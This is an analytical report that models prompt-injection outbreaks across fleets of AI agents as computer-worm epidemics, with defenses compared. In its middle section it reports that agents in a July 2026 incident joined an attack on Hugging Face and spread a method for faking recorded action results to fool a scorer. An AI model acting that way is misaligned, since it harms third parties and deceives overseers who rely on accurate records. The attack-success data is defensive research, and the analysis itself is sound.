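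Adding a second model can also make things worse if it is weaker. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks, 2.5 percent worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53 percent on Qwen3 VL 235B. In a fleet split evenly between the two, the average success rate would be about 28 percent, eleven times the rate in a fleet running only Opus. The mixture would help only against the rare attacks that beat Opus, and 19 to 56 percent of those failed on other models, depending on the model. A company therefore has to choose between using only the stronger model, so that fewer attacks succeed, and mixing models, so that part of the fleet has some chance of surviving the worst attack.

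The competition probably overstates how well ordinary attacks transfer, because participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another. The attacks also didn't have to spread. These figures give only a rough idea of how much a second model would help against messages that agents write themselves during ordinary work, as they did in July.

### Where the comparison with worms fails

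An agent's susceptibility, unlike a machine's, varies with its task and with what the message asks it to do. In the competition, attacks succeeded 4.8 percent of the time on agents using tools such as email and 2.5 percent of the time on coding agents. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16 percent of the time when it was operating a computer through its screen and 9 percent of the time when it was using other tools. Even on the same model, a successful attack often failed when the researchers repeated it.

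Among the July agents, over 90 percent of the board's established users joined the attack on Hugging Face. The board also offered a method for faking the recorded results of an agent's actions, which many agents expected to help them fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that about 7 percent of the agents used it, though the researchers may have missed some cases. Early tests had crashed some agents' systems, and the agents that developed the method at first warned another agent against relying on it. A single value of q for "messages on the board" would have been badly wrong for at least one of these behaviors.

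Agents also change the method while it spreads, so β can rise during an outbreak. In July they developed several increasingly effective versions of the faking technique and posted them for others.

Agents also don't contact each other at random. Some July agents formed teams with others that had the same task. Suppose only 10 percent of a fleet is susceptible, with β at 0.5 and γ at 0.1 per hour. Under random mixing, βs is 0.05, which is below γ, so the outbreak dies out. If susceptible agents send half of their messages to each other and the rest at random, 55 percent of their messages reach susceptible agents. Each infected agent then initially causes 0.275 new infections per hour, which is above γ, so the outbreak grows.

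The values for working deployments are the least certain. The AgentWorm projection used assumed contact and cleaning rates, and the July counts of participants don't measure how often agents read the board. If an operator knows only that c is between 1 and 10 per hour and q is between 0.01 and 0.8, then with γ at 0.1, R0 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 80, so an infection might die out at once or double about every five minutes.

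Operators could narrow this range before an outbreak. They could use message logs to count how many other copies each copy reaches and to identify the hubs. To estimate q, they would need to test the agents in a sealed environment, on their real tasks and with several kinds of message. To measure γ and the response delay, they could plant a harmless test message without warning their staff and record how long the staff take to find it and clean every copy that has passed it on.

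## Which interventions slowed or stopped outbreaks

Defenders can make fewer machines susceptible, reduce contacts, remove infections faster or cut off a central service that the outbreak depends on. Timing also matters. In the earlier example with 10,000 susceptible copies, β at 1 per hour and no cleanup, new infections peak after 9.2 hours, when half the copies are infected. Cutting off all contact 2.2 hours before the peak would keep 90 percent of the copies uninfected, compared with only 10 percent if it happened 2.2 hours after the peak.

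Defenders mostly acted late against the classic worms. Operators blocked Slammer's port after the worm had infected nearly every machine it could. Only about a fifth of the machines that Code Red infected on July 19 had the patch five days later.

### Blocking addresses and filtering content

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated how quickly defenders would have had to act to contain Code Red using either of two methods. In address blocking, defenders identify each infected machine and drop everything it sends. In content filtering, they learn to recognize the worm and drop any traffic that contains it, whichever machine sends it.

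The simulations had 360,000 vulnerable machines and ran for 24 hours. Moore and colleagues reported the average and a bad case that only one outbreak in twenty exceeded, because a worm that happens to find a few victims early can infect far more machines than average. After four hours with no defense, the worm had infected 55 percent of the machines on average and 80 percent in the bad case.

If every machine took part in the defense, address blocking kept the infection to 1 percent only when defenders reacted within 20 minutes. With content filtering, they had two hours to react.

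The 20-minute limit follows from the equations. If defenders block each infected machine T hours after its infection, R0 is βsT, which is below 1 only if T is shorter than the average time an infected machine needs to find a victim. In the simulations, where each infected machine made 10 attempts per second, that time was 20 minutes. A content filter stops all the infected machines at once, so defenders have to deploy it only once, before the outbreak gets too large.

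The same reasoning gives approximate time limits for the real worms, using the rates from earlier sections:

| Worm | Address blocking has to act within | Content filtering has to act within, to keep the infection to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 33 minutes | 5.9 hours |
| Witty | 6 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Slammer | 14 seconds | 2 minutes |

These are average cases, with Code Red and Slammer starting from one machine and Witty from the 160 it had infected after half a minute. Code Red's limit is longer than 20 minutes because the fitted infection rate was lower than the rate used in the simulations.

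Moore and colleagues found similar limits for hypothetical faster worms. At 100 attempts per second, keeping the infection to 10 percent required address blocking within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18. (They also give 18 minutes to keep it to 1 percent, but scaling down the two-hour Code Red result gives 12.) At 1,000 attempts per second, even content filtering had to start within two minutes, which rules out waiting for a person to decide.

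These results assume that everybody takes part. Moore and colleagues also tested partial participation on a map of the internet as of July 19, 2001, with content filters that started after two hours. When 75 percent of customer networks filtered their traffic, the worm infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5 percent. Large providers also carry other networks' traffic, and the top ten were on almost 90 percent of the routes between vulnerable machines.

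Filters with small gaps could not contain a fast worm. If a worm made 100 infection attempts per second, filters at the top 100 providers could not keep the infection below 18 percent, even if they started within a second. About 1 percent of the routes between machines bypassed the filters. Without filters, each infected machine would initially have found about 28 victims per hour. With them, it would still have found about 0.3 per hour, enough for the outbreak to grow roughly 1,800-fold in a day. To end such an outbreak, defenders would also have to clean each infected machine within about three hours on average.

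### Limiting new contacts

Filters require somebody to notice the outbreak first, but a limit on contacts can work from the start. Williamson (2002) observed in *Throttling Viruses* that a healthy computer contacts new machines fairly slowly and mostly returns to ones it has used recently, while an infected computer contacts as many different machines as it can. Williamson therefore proposed a throttle that limits only the rate of connections to new machines. In a later test, the throttle took less than a second to stop the real worm Nimda from spreading.

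Moore and colleagues estimated that a throttle on every machine could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten without disturbing most normal traffic, though growth would remain exponential. The gain is larger for faster worms. If each machine could contact only one new machine per second, Code Red's doubling time would have risen from 23 minutes to 2.3 hours, and Slammer's from 10 seconds to 11 hours.

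If only half the machines had had the throttle, the other half would have continued at full speed, and Slammer's doubling time would have risen only to 20 seconds. Owners also have little reason to install a throttle, because it mainly protects other people's machines. The throttle was not yet a product about two years after Code Red, when ITBusiness.ca interviewed Williamson.

A central service can limit all its users at once. *Virus Throttling Instant Messaging* analyzed the contact lists of all the users of a messaging network and concluded that a worm would spread more slowly and less completely there than Hindocha and Chien had predicted. It also concluded that a throttle, which would be fairly easy to add at the server, would reduce the damage much further. In *IM Security Virus Throttling in Scale Free Networks*, Williamson writes that the limit affects the users with the most contacts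 most strongly, which removes much of the advantage that hubs give a worm. Williamson also writes that throttling can only contain a virus until a more definite remedy is ready.

### Safer defaults in Windows XP

In August 2004, Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which switched on the built-in firewall by default and urged users to turn on automatic updates. The firewall rejects connections the computer did not initiate, so a scanning worm usually can't reach a flaw behind it. The default therefore lowers s even for flaws nobody has discovered yet.

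Large worm outbreaks became rarer around this time, and Kristoff, the network operator who described Slammer, partly credits the firewall. Later worms also relied more on routes a firewall leaves open. For example, Storm spread by email, and Conficker spread partly through USB sticks.

But other things changed in the same years. Attackers became more interested in money, and a botnet that nobody notices earns more than a worm that brings down networks. Many households bought broadband routers, which also block uninvited connections. Software in general became harder to attack. These changes happened gradually, so we can't separate their effects from the timing of the decline alone. Comparing similar computers with and without the firewall during the same outbreak would give much better evidence.

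Even with the new defaults, Conficker infected millions of machines four years after Service Pack 2. Many users had probably opened the firewall for file sharing or turned off automatic updates. Still, defaults protect people who never think about security, and turning the sandbox on by default would have helped the OpenClaw users who had left it off.

### How fast owners patch

The most detailed early study of patching is *Security holes... Who cares?* (Rescorla, 2003). It followed 891 web servers after a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption package, was announced on July 30, 2002. Rescorla expected the servers' administrators to be more careful than most because they had chosen to run security software. After two weeks, more than two-thirds of the servers were still vulnerable.

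In the first month, the vulnerable percentage followed

V = 36e^(−0.11t) + 60,

where t is in days. Half of the administrators who were going to respond did so within about a week. The constant of 60 represents servers whose administrators did nothing. Then, on September 13, a worm called Slapper began to exploit the flaw. Patching resumed, and the vulnerable share fell from about 60 percent toward a third.

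In a 2004 post to a network operators' mailing list, Sean Donelan wrote that about 40 percent of owners patch before an attack and another 40 percent after it, a pattern he called the "40/40 rule." If 40 percent of machines have the patch when a worm appears, the number of infected machines takes only two-thirds longer to double than it would with no patching.

Servers run by large hosting companies were much less likely to stay vulnerable. After 27 days, 71 percent of servers at providers with one to four servers in the sample were still vulnerable, compared with 15 percent of the 69 servers at Verio. One administrator's decision at a large company could protect many customers who might never have heard of the flaw.

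Administrators could also have closed the hole by changing one setting to turn off an outdated version of the encryption protocol. At most 10 servers ever appeared to have this change. More than 90 percent of software vendors' warnings did not mention the option, so Rescorla suspects that most administrators didn't know about it.

Many owners are still slow to act, as they were to revoke the npm tokens exposed in November 2025. Some 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619* (Cran, 2026) reports that in October 2026, about three in four PHP services that disclosed their version were running 8.1 or older. PHP's developers no longer publish fixes for those versions. *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* reports outdated PHP on over 70 percent of the WordPress sites that Censys could reach. Both figures count old software at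 one point in time, so they don't show how quickly owners install an available fix.

Attackers can move faster than that. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the number of addresses attacking React2Shell, a web software flaw from 2025, grew 27-fold between the second and sixth day after its disclosure. The number doubled every 20 hours on average.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

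Defenders tried to act before attackers could scale up in this way when security researchers at the company Calif used AI to develop working attacks on two old PHP flaws that others had considered impossible to exploit. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The researchers told the PHP Foundation, which spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release on October 21, 2026, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026).

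The plan for secrecy mostly worked, but Amazon detected an attempted attack on October 17 (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*), and details leaked on October 20. CrowdSec, which sells protection against such attacks, used the leak to write a content filter.

| October 21, UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:13 | CrowdSec releases its filter |
| 10:37 | The filter blocks its first matching request |
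| 13:34 | Official records of the flaws appear |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

Security agencies in several countries advised organizations that could not patch immediately to consider taking their systems offline. The Wikimedia Foundation took some of its systems offline, which cut some users off from parts of Wikipedia (Alion, 2026, *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*). Websites of the Finnish government and Edinburgh's city council also went down that day. Japanese banks went offline too (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Organizations were much more willing to use a stopgap than the OpenSSL administrators had been in 2002, perhaps because the warnings mentioned it.

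The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded by October 22. By October 26, a researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins on deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there was still no sign of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. By then, the security company Unit 42 had withdrawn its claim that attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government agency.

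The difficulty of the attack may have mattered more than the rapid response. No public version worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation. CrowdSec saw 1,187 addresses try the attack in five days, and half of them sent only one request. Known methods need several requests to the same server, but only 24 addresses sent ten or more to a single sensor. In the equations, q was close to zero for most attackers, so they would have had little success even if nobody had patched.

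Patching alone is an unlikely explanation, because many servers ran versions with no official fix. If three-quarters of servers stayed vulnerable, patching would lengthen the doubling time of a worm with a reliable attack by only a third. (The true share might be lower, because some operating system vendors patch old versions themselves, and servers that disclose their version may not be typical.) The early fixes for large hosts could still have protected many websites.

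The temporary shutdowns can't explain the whole result either. One laboratory recorded its busiest hour of attempts on the morning of October 26, days after Wikipedia was back online, and mass exploitation still did not follow. Shutdowns may have protected some sites in the first hours, when nobody knew how reliable the attackers' tools were. Six weeks later, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

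A lack of reports also doesn't prove that nobody broke in, since victims may not have noticed or may have kept quiet. The security company Trail of Bits says it has an unreleased attack that works on standard installations, and a skilled attacker could have one too.

PHP2Shell also involved no known worm. Attackers sent requests from machines they already controlled, and as far as anyone knows, the compromised servers did not attack others. The emergency is good evidence that defenders can distribute filters and fixes within hours when they have had months to prepare, but it provides little evidence about whether these measures would have contained an attack that spread by itself.

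### What an operator of agents could do

An operator of AI agents can shut down infected copies one at a time, which is like blocking addresses, or change something for every copy at once, which is like filtering content. If β is 0.5 per hour and all copies are susceptible, shutting copies down individually works only if it happens within two hours of infection on average. The operator has almost 14 hours from the first case to block the infectious message everywhere if it wants to keep the outbreak below 1,000 of 100,000 copies.

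However, agents often rewrite what they pass on. Moore and colleagues noted that content filtering could be no better than address blocking against a worm that changes its form for every victim. If a filter recognized 90 percent of the rewritten messages, the infection would still double about every 14 hours, and the operator would have to clean more than 5 percent of infected copies per hour to stop it.

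The main options differ in how quickly they work and who can use them:

| Action | What it changes | Likely speed | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the hosted model | stops all spread between hosted copies | minutes after a decision | the developer |
| Revoke keys | lowers c, and raises γ if copies can't work without them | minutes for keys the owner knows about | the owner of each account or service |
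| Revert to an earlier version | lowers s if the earlier version resists the message | minutes to a day if hosted | the developer |
| Reset memory | raises γ, but copies can be infected again | minutes if automated | the operator |
| Isolate runs from each other | lowers c, and q if infectious text can't be saved | immediate if set up in advance | the operator |
| Limit messages | lowers c | immediate if set up in advance | whoever runs the message channel |

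Suspending the agents is the fastest way to stop an outbreak that nobody yet understands. Most of the delay comes from the time people take to respond. OpenAI noticed the July 2026 incident only after the attack on Hugging Face was over, so a switch that worked in seconds would have made little difference.

Revoking keys helps if an infected copy needs an account to reach others, but stolen keys that nobody knows about remain valid. Revocation is harder when the agents belong to different companies. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a system called BlockA2A, which gives agents verifiable identities and a shared log so that different kinds of agents can recognize a revoked one. The survey still lists secure large-scale coordination as an open problem.

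Reverting to an older version works only if that version is less susceptible. OpenAI fixed its overly agreeable GPT-4o with a rollback, but a rollback would not stop an outbreak that exploited a weakness shared by every version.

A memory reset has to cover everywhere the agent might read the infectious text again, such as its standing instructions and any shared message board. Even after a complete reset, the agent is as easy to infect as before.

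*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "cure" that combines cleaning with immunization for teams of agents that work with images and text. The cure makes agents resistant before exposure and helps infected agents recover, so it lowers s and raises γ. An operator would have to keep attackers from using the channel that distributes cures.

Isolation and message limits are the only options in the table that can work before anyone notices a problem. But Williamson's proposed throttle on new contacts might miss agents that infect only their usual teammates, or that post one message on a board that hundreds of others read. The operator would also need to limit how many copies can read an unreviewed message.

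An operator could also keep suspect copies out of shared channels. In 2010, Scott Charney of Microsoft proposed that internet providers quarantine infected computers and help clean them before letting them reconnect. *Internet Quarantines* (2010), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, notes that some private networks already checked whether a computer had current patches before admitting it. A message board for agents could accept only copies that run the current prompt and have passed a recent check.

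Most of these controls don't work on openly released weights, because the developer doesn't run the copies. A hosting site can stop further downloads, and a cloud company can close the account that runs an infected copy, but neither can clean a machine in somebody's office. Each owner would have to protect their own copies, and the patching studies suggest that many would wait until after an attack. Defenders would have more control over the services that such agents need, because a service can refuse an infected agent's messages or cancel its key without access to its weights.

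### What defenses cost

A defense that makes agents suspicious can also make them less useful. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. They sent one agent a malicious message meant to make the team cause an explosion. They ran 36 simulations for each combination of five OpenAI models and five conditions.

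In two conditions, the agents received written safety instructions. The passive version told them to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to counteract the spread. In two others, each agent received a "vaccine", a false memory of safely handling a different malicious request. In this memory, the agent either just refused the request or also warned its colleagues.

To measure cooperation, the researchers gave agents harmless but unusual instructions and counted how often they complied.

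| Defense | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The written instructions prevented roughly 11 explosions per 100 attacks, but they also made agents refuse 26 to 35 more of every 100 harmless requests. The effect was much worse for one version of GPT-4o, which followed 92 percent of the harmless requests without a defense and 17 percent with active instructions.

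Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. If an operator receives 1,000 unusual but harmless requests for every attack, it would lose about 3,300 useful responses for each explosion that passive instructions prevent. That might be worthwhile in a chemistry laboratory but not in a customer-service department.

The active vaccine did not measurably reduce cooperation on average, so it looks like the better choice. The passive vaccine's benefit was small enough to be due to chance, and it didn't help GPT-4o mini at all. The tests used models from 2024, simple attacks and one kind of workplace. Compliance with odd requests is also a rough measure of cooperation, since a team could comply with all of them and still work badly together.

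Other interventions have more obvious drawbacks. Taking a website offline or suspending a hosted model cuts off every user, so temporary limits are easiest to justify when a fix is only hours away, as it was for PHP.

### The interventions compared

The ratings in the last column refer to how well the evidence supports the stated effect on outbreaks.

| Intervention | Historical evidence | When it acted | Agent equivalent | Strength of evidence |
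|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching (lowers s) | many Code Red and OpenSSL owners waited for an attack | often after the peak | change weights, prompt or permissions | strong that partial patching only slows a worm |
| Safer defaults (lower s) | fewer mass worms after Windows XP Service Pack 2 | before outbreaks | sandbox switched on by default | moderate for worms, because other causes changed too; strong in AgentWorm's laboratory tests |
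| Content filtering (lowers c) | Slammer's port block relieved networks but prevented few infections | after the peak | block a known message for every copy | moderate, mostly from simulations; weak for messages that agents rewrite |
| Address blocking (raises γ) | contained Code Red in simulations if every machine took part | within 20 minutes of each infection | shut down or cut off each infected copy | moderate, from simulations and the equations |
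| Throttling (lowers c) | stopped Nimda in a test | from the first contacts | limit messages and readers | moderate for scanning worms, weak for agents |
| Cleaning (raises γ) | Conficker infections fell 37 percent a year | mostly after the peak | reset memory and delete infectious files | strong that slow cleaning leaves a long tail |
| Shutdown (raises γ) | activity fell when many OpenAI runs ended in July 2026 | after hundreds had joined the attack | suspend the hosted model | weak, from one incident in which the reason for the shutdown is unknown |
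| Control of a central service | WannaCry's web address, Conficker's domains, npm's registry | hours to months after the start | revoke keys, close a shared board | strong for stopping further harm through that service, weak for cleaning up |
| Temporary access limits (lower c) | websites went offline during the PHP emergency | before any mass exploitation | disconnect agents until a fix is ready | weak, because few attackers had a reliable method |
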